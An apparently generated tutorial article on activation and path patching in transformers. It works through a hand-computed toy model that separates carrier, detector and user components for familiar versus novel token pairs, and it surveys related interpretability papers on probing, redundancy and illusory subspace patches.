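# Activation and path patching between familiar and unfamiliar token pairs

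## What patching between familiar and unfamiliar inputs measures

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network cause a given behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies some of the numbers it computes on one input into its run on the other, and measures how much the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that explains trained networks by their internal computations. Researchers have used it to study how language models recall facts and how image models count objects.

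Patching can also locate where a model responds to familiarity. Two adjacent tokens form a familiar pair if the model has learned to treat them as a unit, and a novel pair if it has not. "Social Security", the name of the United States public pension system, is a familiar pair to a language model trained on English text, where the two words often appear together. "Hot Security" is a novel pair. The model continues the two phrases differently, partly because "Social" and "Hot" are different words and partly because only the first phrase is familiar. The difficulty is finding the parts of the model that respond to familiarity rather than to the change of word.

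### The parts of a transformer

Language models work on tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokeniser splits text into these tokens, and a common word is usually one token. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of terms that are split. "Social security" is two tokens, although the phrase means something that neither word means alone, and "Harvard" without a space in front of it is split into "Har" and "vard". In both cases the model has to combine the two tokens.

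Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for every token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that vocabulary entry, and each layer adds something to it. This running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out, leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, as

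stream after layer n = embedding + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attentionₙ + MLPₙ)

Because the components only add to the residual stream, an experimenter can replace one term in the sum with another and run the later computation on the result.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. At the position of "Security", a head computes a query vector from the stream and takes its dot product with a key vector from every position up to and including its own. It scales these scores and applies a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1, called the attention pattern. The head then averages the value vectors of the same positions, weighted by this pattern, and adds a linear transformation of the average to the stream at "Security". If the weights are 0.9 on "Social" and 0.1 on "Security", most of what the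 head adds comes from "Social".

An attention head has four learned matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, for queries, keys, values and output. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) made it standard to describe a head by two products of these matrices. The QK matrix, W_QᵀW_K, determines which positions receive weight. The OV matrix, W_O W_V, determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. So a head can behave differently on "Social Security" and "Hot Security" because its attention pattern changes, or because the values it moves change while the pattern stays the same.

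The other half of a layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which consists of neurons. A neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its input weights and adds a bias to get its pre-activation. A nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, converts the pre-activation into the activation. The neuron then multiplies its output weights by the activation and adds the result to the stream. MLPs process each position separately, so any information at "Security" about the preceding word must have come through an attention head. Before the first attention layer, the streams at "Security" are identical in both phrases. In Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, each layer's attention and MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP layer also depends only on the current token, as Gurnee and colleagues note.

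After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Patching between the two inputs tests which heads and neurons at the second token's position make the model respond differently when the first token is "Social" rather than "Hot".

### Two meanings of bigram behaviour

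A bigram is a sequence of two tokens, and the literature uses "bigram behaviour" for two abilities that are easy to confuse.

A language model can predict the next token from the current token alone. Given only "N", GPT-2 favours continuations such as "athan" and "ancy" (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023, *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*). Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, isolated this ability. They froze the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models and trained a mask that sets most weights to zero while the rest still approximate the statistics of token pairs. About 10 million parameters were enough regardless of model size, up to roughly a billion parameters. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the non-embedding parameters gave surprisals (negative log-probabilities) that correlated at 0.959 with those of a true bigram model. The first MLP layer contained the largest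 share of these parameters.

Recognition is a separate ability from prediction and happens one position later. The model predicts at "Social", where it raises the logit of "Security". It recognizes the phrase at "Security", after reading both words, and this requires attention. A mechanism that predicts only from the current token gives the same output at "Security" in both phrases, so it doesn't contribute to the difference between them. Chang and Bergen's result about the first MLP layer is therefore not evidence about where recognition happens.

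The two could still be connected. Chang and Bergen also found that the first layer turns the residual stream sharply towards representations of the next token. A later head that attends from "Security" back to "Social" might then pick up some information about the model's prediction for the next token, and a neuron could compare that prediction with the actual token. This mechanism is a conjecture that patching could test.

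### Why a probe is not enough

The easiest way to look for familiarity is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues did this for 21 compound words in Pythia models. They looked for neurons that fire on a particular pair of words but not when either word appears with a different one, and for each compound they found many that separated the cases almost perfectly. On a wider corpus, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For "social security", the summed activations of three neurons from one layer still distinguished the compound from nearly everything else in the text.

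That is good evidence that the information is there, but it doesn't show that later layers use it, and the paper itself warns that probing gives limited insight into causation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a 2026 paper on what conclusions such experiments support, gives one reason: many probes can be equally accurate while picking out different directions in the activations, so we can't tell from accuracy which of those directions, if any, the model uses.

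A probe can distinguish familiar pairs from unfamiliar ones even if the model does not. If a head only copies the identity of the previous word into the residual stream at "Security", both words are available at that position. A probe trained on a list of pairs can score well by learning that "Social" occurs mostly in the familiar half of the list.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what probes could decode with what affected the output in an image model trained to count black shapes on a grid. In the final layers, probes could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the image patches that contained shapes, yet replacing those activations left the model's answer unchanged. This is less surprising than it sounds, because this type of classifier takes its answer from one special summary token, so whatever an image patch holds after the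 last attention step cannot affect the output. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, but replacing the activations there flipped the answer from 1 to 2. This result is more troubling for anyone who relies on probes, because a search by probe accuracy would have missed the activations that affected the answer. The evidence comes from a single small vision model on synthetic images, though the pattern held over 20 image pairs.

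The remedy is to intervene, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did by removing a property from a model's representation and measuring the damage to the model's main task. According to a review of that literature in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the result was that probing performance "need not correlate with task importance". Activation patching is more precise than removal because it replaces one specific value with another that the model produced on a closely similar input.

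### Donor run, recipient run, patched run

The procedure takes three runs. In the donor run, the model processes "Social Security" and the experimenter saves its internal activations. In the recipient run, it processes "Hot Security" and the experimenter records the output. The patched run also uses "Hot Security", but the experimenter replaces the output of a chosen component, such as one attention head at the position of "Security", with the value saved from the donor run. Later components then compute as usual from the altered residual stream. The experimenter repeats the patched run for every component of interest. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call the two inputs source and destination. They advise starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, before moving to single heads and neurons.

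To say how far the output moved, one needs a metric: a single number per run, often the difference between two logits. The recovered fraction puts that number on a common scale:

recovered fraction = (patched metric − novel metric) / (familiar metric − novel metric)

In this example with invented values, the metric is the logit of "Administration" minus the logit of "guard". It is 6.0 after "Social Security" and 2.0 after "Hot Security". Copying one head's output from the first run into the second raises the second run's metric from 2.0 to 5.0. The recovered fraction is (5.0 − 2.0) / (6.0 − 2.0) = 0.75, so this one activation restores three quarters of the difference between the runs. A fraction of 0 would mean the patch had no effect, and 1 would mean it restored the full difference.

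The fraction can fall outside that range. A patched metric of 7.0 gives 1.25, and one of 1.0 gives −0.25, a shift away from the donor run. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026), like most of the field, takes the formula from a 2022 study of factual recall by Meng and colleagues. It warns that when the two unpatched runs score nearly the same, the denominator is so small that tiny changes produce enormous percentages. By contrast, the unpatched runs in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model compares numbers, were 10 to 13 logits apart on average. For word pairs, the fraction is therefore useful only if the unpatched model treats the familiar and the novel pair clearly differently.

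A high fraction is also weak evidence of where the computation happens. The donor activation of a head in layer 8 comes from a run in which every earlier layer has also processed "Social Security". If a component in layer 3 computed the result and the layer 8 head only passed it along, patching the head can still restore everything.

### Denoising and noising

Denoising copies an activation from the familiar run into the novel run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the familiar behaviour. Noising copies an activation from the novel run into the familiar run to test whether the activation it replaces is necessary to maintain that behaviour. The formula is the same for noising, but the value starts at 1 and the effect is how far it drops.

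Noising and denoising can give different results for the same head. Suppose that noising the head from the example lowers the metric on the familiar run only from 6.0 to 5.6, a recovered fraction of 0.9. Denoising the head restores three quarters of the difference between the runs, but noising it removes only a tenth. This would happen if a second head supplied the same information, because either head would be enough on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to an OR gate. They also describe backup heads, which become active only when another head fails, and cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 0.7 of the lost effect.

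In an AND gate, by contrast, a component needs two inputs at once, so restoring either input alone does nothing, while corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. Their example is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. If random words replace both "Nobel" and "Peace" in the novel input, denoising finds only the neuron, while noising finds the neuron, the head and both embeddings. Changing "Social Security" to "Hot Security" leaves "Security" in place, so denoising the head alone would be enough to restore a circuit of this kind.

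Some papers define the fraction relative to the recipient run, so that 0 means no change in both directions. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this and reports the mean of the two directions. For the head above, that mean would be (0.75 + 0.1) / 2, or about 0.43, which would hide the gap between directions that suggests redundancy.

### Path patching

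Activation patching replaces what a component sends to all later components. Path patching replaces only what it sends to one chosen later component and leaves its other connections at their original values.

The smallest case is one head followed by one MLP. If x is the incoming stream, A(x) the head's output and M the function that the MLP computes, the result is

x + A(x) + M(x + A(x))

The head's output contributes directly to the final stream and is also an input to the MLP. Activation patching replaces the output in both places. Path patching can replace it in the MLP's input alone, to measure the head's effect through the MLP. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalise this to any network. They expand the computation until every path from input to output has its own copy of the input, then choose which of the two inputs each copy receives.

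A head might affect the logits only through a neuron, or it might affect them directly while the neuron amplifies the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that activation patching the head and the neuron one at a time gives the same results in both cases, so path patching is needed to tell them apart.

Path patching can also show that a simple account is incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied induction heads, which continue text that has already occurred in the prompt, in a small two-layer model. In the standard account, the value input of these heads depends only on the token embedding. Keeping only that direct path explained 64.1% of the heads' effect on the model's loss. Also letting the same token reach them through first-layer heads raised this to 86.2%.

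Implementations of path patching differ in what they hold fixed. The original procedure, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), first runs the model on both inputs. A third run patches the sending head, freezes all other heads at their original values and records what would reach the receiver. A fourth run inserts that value. Because the MLPs recompute freely during the third run, a "direct" effect in that paper can pass through MLPs but not through other heads. This matters a good deal for familiar pairs, because the component that detects whether two words belong together may well be an MLP neuron, and the procedure would then attribute the neuron's effect to the head.

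Researchers can use these tools to sort a model's components by their role in recognition. A carrier moves a token's identity to another position without checking whether the pair is familiar. A detector's output is the first to depend on whether the two tokens belong together. A user reads a detector's output and changes later computation because of it. In a simple chain from carrier to detector to user, denoising any one of them can restore the full logit difference, so the recovered fraction alone does not distinguish them.

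## A hand-computed example: separating detectors from users

The tests that distinguish carriers, detectors and users are easiest to follow in a model small enough to compute by hand. This example uses a constructed model with round numbers for weights, not a trained one.

The model takes two tokens as input. Its familiar pairs are (a,b) and (c,d). Swapping the second tokens gives two novel recombined pairs, (a,d) and (c,b), so every token occurs equally often in the familiar and novel sets. In the formulas, a letter equals 1 if that token is present in its position and 0 otherwise.

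- H is an attention head that copies the identity of the first token to the second position. Its output is the vector (a, c).
- D = ReLU(a + b − 1) + ReLU(c + d − 1). It reads the first token from H and the second from the embedding.
- U = D.
- B = a, which it also reads from H.
- The metric is m = 0.5D + 2U + 1.5B.

D equals 1 only when both tokens of a familiar pair are present, so D is the detector, H is a carrier and U is a user. B responds to one particular first token, whatever follows it. In "Social Security", B would correspond to everything the model does because the first word is "Social", including what it would also do on "Social Guard".

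| Input | D | U | B | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a,b), familiar | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| (c,d), familiar | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| (a,d), novel | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (c,b), novel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Patching one component at a time

The donor run is (a,b) and the recipient run is (c,b). The metric is 4 in the donor run and 0 in the recipient run, so the recovered fraction is the patched metric divided by 4.

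Patching H gives the rest of the model a = 1 and c = 0, and b was already present. D, U and B all become 1, so the metric rises to 4 and the recovered fraction is 100%. Patching D sets D to 1, and U also becomes 1 because it reads D. B still receives a = 0 from the unpatched head, so it stays at 0. The metric is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, or 62.5%. Patching U alone gives 2, or 50%, and patching B alone gives 1.5, or 37.5%.

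The four fractions add up to 250%, so they are not shares of a whole. The total exceeds 100% because patching H also changes everything that reads H, and patching D also changes U.

The ranking H, D, U, B does not identify the detector. H ranks first, but it is a carrier that would do exactly the same for a novel pair. D ranks above U only because D also has a small positive weight of its own in the metric. If that weight were −0.5 instead of 0.5, the metric on (a,b) would be 3, and patching would recover 50% for D and 67% for U. U would then rank above D, although neither component's role had changed.

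### Patching one connection at a time

Path patching measures the effect of each connection separately. If only D receives the donor value of H, D and then U become 1 while B stays at 0, and the recovered fraction is 62.5%. If only B receives it, the fraction is 37.5%. Together, these two connections account for the whole effect of H. If only U receives the donor value of D, while D's direct contribution to the metric stays at 0, the fraction is 50%.

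The most informative result is that patching H while holding D at its original value leaves U unchanged, because U reads only D. H therefore affects U entirely through D, and U receives no information about the first token by any other route.

That zero depends on keeping D fixed. If D is an MLP neuron, the original path patching procedure recomputes it and would give 50% for the "direct" connection from H to U.

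The expansion that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use avoids the ambiguity, because it keeps the paths separate. In the constructed model it yields three copies of H:

m = 0.5·D(H₁) + 2·U(D(H₂)) + 1.5·B(H₃)

Setting H₁ alone to the donor value recovers 12.5%, H₂ alone 50% and H₃ alone 37.5%. These add up to 100% because the metric is a weighted sum of D, U and B. In a real network, they need not add up to 100%.

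The same expansion turns an explanation into something testable. A hypothesis names the important paths. The experimenter leaves those on the original input, switches all other paths to the counterfactual input, and measures how far the output moves. Averaged over many inputs, the absolute change is the unexplained effect, and

proportion explained = (1 − unexplained effect / total effect) × 100%

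where the total effect is the average change from switching every path. Take the hypothesis that only the path through H, D and U matters. On (a,b), with (c,b) as the counterfactual, the metric falls from 4 to 2 and the hypothesis explains 50%. Adding the direct path from D to the output raises this to 62.5%, and adding B raises it to 100%. The proportion can be negative if the named paths alone do worse than none. Taking absolute values matters as well, because without them an explanation that is 2 too high on one pair and 2 too low on another would look perfect.

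Researchers also use path patching to search backwards from the output. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way to trace four groups of attention heads in CodeLlama-13B.

### From single edges to whole paths

Most automated searches score edges, which are single connections between two components. An edge's score combines the effects of every path through that edge. In the constructed model, the 62.5% for the edge from H to D is the sum of the 12.5% that goes straight from D to the output and the 50% that goes through U. A researcher who sees only the edge score cannot tell how much of it goes through U.

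Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, a method whose name stands for Isolating Path Effects, compute the contribution of one complete path from the input to the output. They do it by passing a difference along the path. At the first component, the difference is its output on the counterfactual input minus its output on the original one. At every later component f, with original input x and incoming difference Δ, the outgoing difference is

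f(x + Δ) − f(x)

Only the next component on the path receives that difference. For the path through H, D and U, the incoming change switches the first token from c to a. D changes by 1 − 0 = 1, U changes by 1, and the metric changes by 2, or 50%, which excludes D's direct contribution.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' expansion already defines the same quantity. Brunello and colleagues contribute a way to calculate it with little compute and an automatic search. The number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the model, so the search begins at the logits and extends a partial path backwards only while its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a complete path never has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. If two continuations of a partial path cancel, the partial path's effect is near zero and the search drops both.

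Their results are mixed. On a well-studied GPT-2 task, the method recovered 97.5% of the components in a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand, but only 47.6% of its edges. On a public benchmark for circuit discovery, which uses a performance ratio where higher is better, it scored 2.24 on GPT-2, compared with 2.30 for ordinary edge patching. On Qwen2.5, a newer model with more layers, it scored 0.35 compared with 1.21, and Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges. The benchmark is also an awkward test of the idea because it accepts only edge scores, so the path scores had to be converted back to edge scores before submission. For familiar pairs, isolating paths is probably most useful after a coarser search has narrowed the candidates to a few.

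### The interaction contrast

Path patching shows that H acts through D. It does not yet show that D responds to the pair rather than to the first token. For that, the experimenter can record a component's value f on all four inputs, without patching anything, and compute

f(a,b) + f(c,d) − f(a,d) − f(c,b)

For D this is 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 2, and for U it is also 2. For B it is 1 + 0 − 1 − 0 = 0. H outputs a vector, so we compute the same sum for each coordinate, which gives (1,0) + (0,1) − (1,0) − (0,1) = (0,0).

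The contrast works because each token appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Any term that depends on only one token therefore cancels, as does any sum of such terms. Only the part that depends on the combination of tokens remains.

The contrast can also locate the step inside a neuron where the dependence arises. The first half of D has the pre-activation a + b − 1, which is 1 on (a,b), −1 on (c,d) and 0 on both novel pairs. Its contrast is 1 − 1 − 0 − 0 = 0, because the neuron has so far only added up evidence about two separate tokens. The ReLU then changes the −1 to 0, which makes the contrast 1.

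A nonzero contrast does not prove that a component detects familiarity, however. Suppose a real head copies the first token with weight 0.9 when the second token is b and 0.6 when it is d, because b generally draws more attention to the preceding word. The coordinate for a then has a contrast of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, although the head treats b the same way after every first token. In general, if f is a product g(first) × h(second), the contrast is

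(g(a) − g(c)) × (h(b) − h(d))

This can have either sign, depending on which tokens the experimenter chose. A familiarity signal should have the same sign for nearly every set of four pairs, so averaging over many sets helps. The exception is when g and h are correlated across the familiar pairs, which might happen if frequent first words tend to go with frequent second words.

D and U have the same contrast, so separating the detector from the user requires combining the contrast with an intervention. If the experimenter holds D at 0 in all four runs, the contrast of U falls from 2 to 0. Holding U at 0 leaves the contrast of D at 2. The dependence on the pair therefore arises at D and passes to U.

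### Changing the donor

The first experiment used the donor (a,b), which differs from the recipient (c,b) in two ways. The donor pair is familiar, and its first token is a. Other donors separate the effects of these two differences. The table gives the metric after each patch into (c,b). The metric is 0 without a patch.

| Patched component | Donor (a,b), familiar | Donor (c,d), familiar | Donor (a,d), novel | Interaction contrast |
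|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2 |
| U | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

When the donor is the other familiar pair, (c,d), patching D or U restores as much as before, even though the donor run contains no a and the recipient contains no d. So D and U carry a general signal that the pair is familiar. Patching H or B restores nothing.

This is weak evidence about H because the donor and the recipient have the same first token, so the patch replaces H's output with an identical one. A third familiar pair (e,f), with its own term in D, gives a stricter test because it shares no token with the recipient. Patching H from (e,f) into (c,b) puts e in front of b, which is not a familiar pair, so the metric stays at 0. Patching D from the same run still raises the metric to 2.5.

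The reverse test uses the novel donor (a,d). Patching H from this run into another novel run produces the full familiar metric of 4, because the copied a is combined with the b already in the recipient. No component had detected a familiar pair in either unpatched run. This shows that H carries a token, not information about whether the pair is familiar.

The donor test separates a general signal from content, which is different from separating detectors from users. If the experimenter splits D into its two neurons, the neuron for (a,b) restores 2.5 when the donor is (a,b) and nothing when the donor is (c,d), because it is a detector of only one pair. The general signal exists only in the sum of the two neurons. A neuron that fails the test with the other familiar pair may therefore still be where recognition of its own pair happens.

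### When both tokens change

So far the recipient has kept the second token. Now let the recipient be (x,y), where neither token belongs to any familiar pair, and let the donor again be (a,b). For this recipient, every letter in the formulas is 0, and so is the metric.

Denoising H supplies a but not b, so the first term of D is ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0. Only B responds, and the patch recovers 37.5% of the difference. Noising H in the (a,b) run removes a, which switches off D, U and B and eliminates 100% of the difference. Denoising the embedding of the second token recovers 0%, while noising it eliminates 62.5%.

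This is the AND case that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, and it also changes the ranking. D still recovers 62.5% when denoised, so it now ranks above H. A researcher who only denoised would find the detector quickly but could miss the connection that supplies it.

Isolating whole paths doesn't help with this, because sending only a or only b along the path through D and U changes nothing. The path through B accounts for 37.5% of the total difference. The other 62.5% can't be assigned to any single path because it requires both tokens, as recognizing a pair always does.

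Redundancy produces the opposite asymmetry. Give the model a second detector D′ that computes the same thing as D, and let the metric be

m = 2.5 × min(1, D + D′) + 1.5B

This is again 4 on (a,b) and 0 on (c,b). Denoising D alone recovers 62.5%, as much as denoising both D and D′. Noising D alone has no effect, because D′ is still on. Only noising both removes the 62.5%. Someone who noised one component at a time would conclude that the model has no detector.

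If the two detectors added up, with 1.25D + 1.25D′ in place of the first term, denoising either one would recover 31.25% and noising either one would remove 31.25%. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) named this third arrangement an ADDER gate and proposed sorting edges by comparing noising and denoising results. An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER gate.

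They checked the sorting in GPT-2 Small by removing one or two edges into the same component, 30 times for each component, and measuring how far the output distribution moved. For AND gates, removing one edge changed the output about as much as removing two. For OR gates, removing one edge changed it very little. For ADDER gates, removing two edges changed it much more than removing one. The single-edge results partly follow from how the method did the sorting, so the evidence comes from comparing them with the two-edge results. The edges into an OR gate also came almost exclusively from components with the same function, while AND gates usually combined different functions, as one would expect if the labels are meaningful.

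The sorting depends on the two searches being equally strict. If noising keeps many more edges than denoising, some ADDER edges will look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore keep about the same number of edges in both searches, a practical rule that does not guarantee correct sorting.

### Compensation by later components

Removing a component from a trained network can change what later components do, and these changes can hide the removed component's importance. Two different mechanisms would look alike in a single test.

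First, we add a backup K to the constructed model. K contributes 1 to the metric when D is on and U is off, and 0 otherwise. On (a,b) the metric is still 4. Noising U removes its contribution of 2, but K adds 1, so the metric falls only to 3.

We now replace K with a counterweight C, which always equals U and subtracts its value from the metric. On (a,b) the metric is 3. Noising U takes away 2 but also switches off C, which adds back 1, so the metric falls to 2. The loss is 1 in both models, half of what U contributes directly, but with C nothing new has switched on.

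Testing in both directions distinguishes the backup from the counterweight in this example. With the backup, denoising U into (c,b) recovers 50%, but noising U removes 25%. With the counterweight, both figures are 33%.

*Interpretability in the Wild* reported backup heads in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task, in which the model reads that Mary and John went somewhere and that John gave something to someone, and should continue with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured one of these heads. Its direct contribution to the logit difference between the two names rose from +0.07 in the intact model to +0.21 after the main heads were removed, while that of a random comparison head stayed near zero. These two measurements cannot show whether the head switched on or its contribution grew in proportion to the missing signal.

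Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They had four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false, and in each model they found one or two neurons responsible for slightly more than half of the verdict. They then changed the signal in these core neurons gradually, from its normal value through a neutral midpoint to its value for the opposite statement. At each step they measured how much later components contributed to the verdict.

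If λ is the strength of the core signal, from +1 (normal) to −1 (reversed), a component that switches on should stay flat and then jump. Instead the contributions followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

A component with a negative slope γ is a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two strengths in between with a median error of 9% of each component's range. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, seven of ten heads followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

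This is good evidence that much of what looks like repair is already at work in the intact model. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components for weights that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold for components in general. The law also holds only between normal and reversed signals. Nobody has yet applied the test to the recognition of word pairs, but it would be easy to patch the suspected detector at half strength as well as at full strength and check whether the later components respond half as much.

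### Patched directions that activate dormant pathways

Familiarity may be represented by a direction in a layer's activations, spread over thousands of neurons, rather than by a single neuron. In that case, researchers patch only the part of the activation that lies along that direction. This is more precise than patching the whole layer, but it introduces a new source of error.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show it in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden values are (x, 0, x), and the output is

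y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only the third unit both varies with the input and affects the output. The first varies with the input, but no later computation uses it, and the second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

The recipient has x = 1 and the donor has x = 5, so their hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The donor's projection on it is 5/√2 and the recipient's is 1/√2. Moving the recipient by the difference adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the donor's.

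The patch succeeds completely without changing the unit that carries the signal. It uses the variation in a disconnected unit to give a nonzero value to a dormant unit, which is 0 on every real input.

The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect on the output, to look for the position of the two names in the indirect object task. In the MLP of layer 8, patching the trained direction lowered the logit difference between the right and the wrong name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP activation raised the difference by 8%. By contrast, a direction trained in the residual stream lowered the difference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after they removed the part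 that has no effect on the main later heads. Patching the whole residual stream lowered it by 123.6%.

These comparisons take little compute, and any claim about a familiarity direction in an MLP should include them. If patching one direction has a large effect while patching the whole layer has none, the direction has probably opened a dormant pathway. Many such directions can exist in an MLP. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to a 768-dimensional stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on the rest of the model.

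Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition is too broad because it can classify even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attribute the observed cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection has some merit for the three-unit network, because Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating its coordinates would make the illusory direction the faithful one. But they reply that in a transformer such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the computation.

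*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) introduced the broader term hidden pathway for anything that is inactive on natural inputs but activates and changes behaviour under an intervention. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B, so that they knew which successful patches depended on them. On one of their two tasks, choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100% of DAS's successes ran mainly through the planted pathways when these showed up as unusual activity in single neurons. Measuring how far a patched activation lay from its nearest natural neighbours did not reveal this, and did worse than guessing on that task.

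Liu and Chen got better results with a test further downstream, which forced every later neuron back into the range it takes on natural inputs with the same output and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This usually identified patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism, except when the planted pathway kept every neuron within its natural range and only the combination of values was abnormal. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on out-of-range neurons. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, though that search deliberately excluded the most natural directions.

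So the danger is greatest for optimised directions, and patching whole components is the safer starting point. It isn't perfectly safe, though, because patching U in the constructed model leaves D at 0 while U is 1, a combination that none of the four inputs produces.

### Information that is present but unused

Finally, we add a component R to the constructed model that equals D but has no connection to anything later. Its interaction contrast is 2, the same as D's, and a probe would read familiarity from it perfectly, but patching it recovers 0%. Like a probe, the contrast measures activations and cannot show whether the model uses them.

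*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a similar result in trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer. The inputs were sequences of nested brackets of many types, such as "([{}])", where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes could decode a bracket's nesting depth and the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure. Attention in the second layer went almost entirely from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket.

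Removing the direction for depth from the residual stream did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Removing a small subspace for distance did almost nothing, although removing a random subspace of the same size did substantial damage. Masking the one attention connection to the matching bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random connection. Consistent with this, patching in the residual stream from an uncorrupted run recovered nothing before the second attention layer and everything after it.

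The same pattern appeared in a templated English task where a verb had to agree with its subject. Masking the connection from the verb to its subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four trained models. The fourth evidently solved the task another way, which is a reason to repeat patching experiments on more than one model.

When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys, however, they found that depth and distance help determine where the second layer attends. The model apparently uses them to choose the matching bracket, after which the copies in the residual stream no longer matter. A familiarity signal could behave the same way. If a head in layer 3 used it to decide where to attend, a probe in layer 8 might still read it from the stream, but patching it there would have no effect.

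## Choosing the unfamiliar prompt and the metric

The constructed model has four inputs and one metric, but in a trained model the experimenter has to choose a novel input and a metric from many candidates. Either choice can change which components appear important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) measures how large these changes can be.

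### Noise or a related word

Meng and colleagues' 2022 study of factual recall produced its recipient runs by adding random noise to the embeddings of a prompt's subject. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. Zhang and Nanda compared this method to swapping the subject for a related one with the same number of tokens, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". In both cases they denoised, patching activations from the original prompt into the recipient run.

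For factual recall, they used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts, on which the model gave the correct next token an average probability of 49.0%. They patched MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five adjacent layers at a time. When they corrupted the prompt with noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, in line with Meng and colleagues' claim that the model recalls facts in its early-to-middle MLP layers. When they replaced words instead, the peak almost disappeared. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with word replacement. Part of the peak came from patching several layers at once. With noise, and with probability as the metric, a five-layer window gave a peak 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects.

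However, on addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, word replacement concentrated the effect in fewer layers than noise did, by up to a factor of four.

The second comparison used the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, with 500 prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Zhang and Nanda either added noise to the second "John" or replaced it with "Mary", which changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John". They then patched each attention head in turn and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect.

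| Corruption | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related word | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Related word | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
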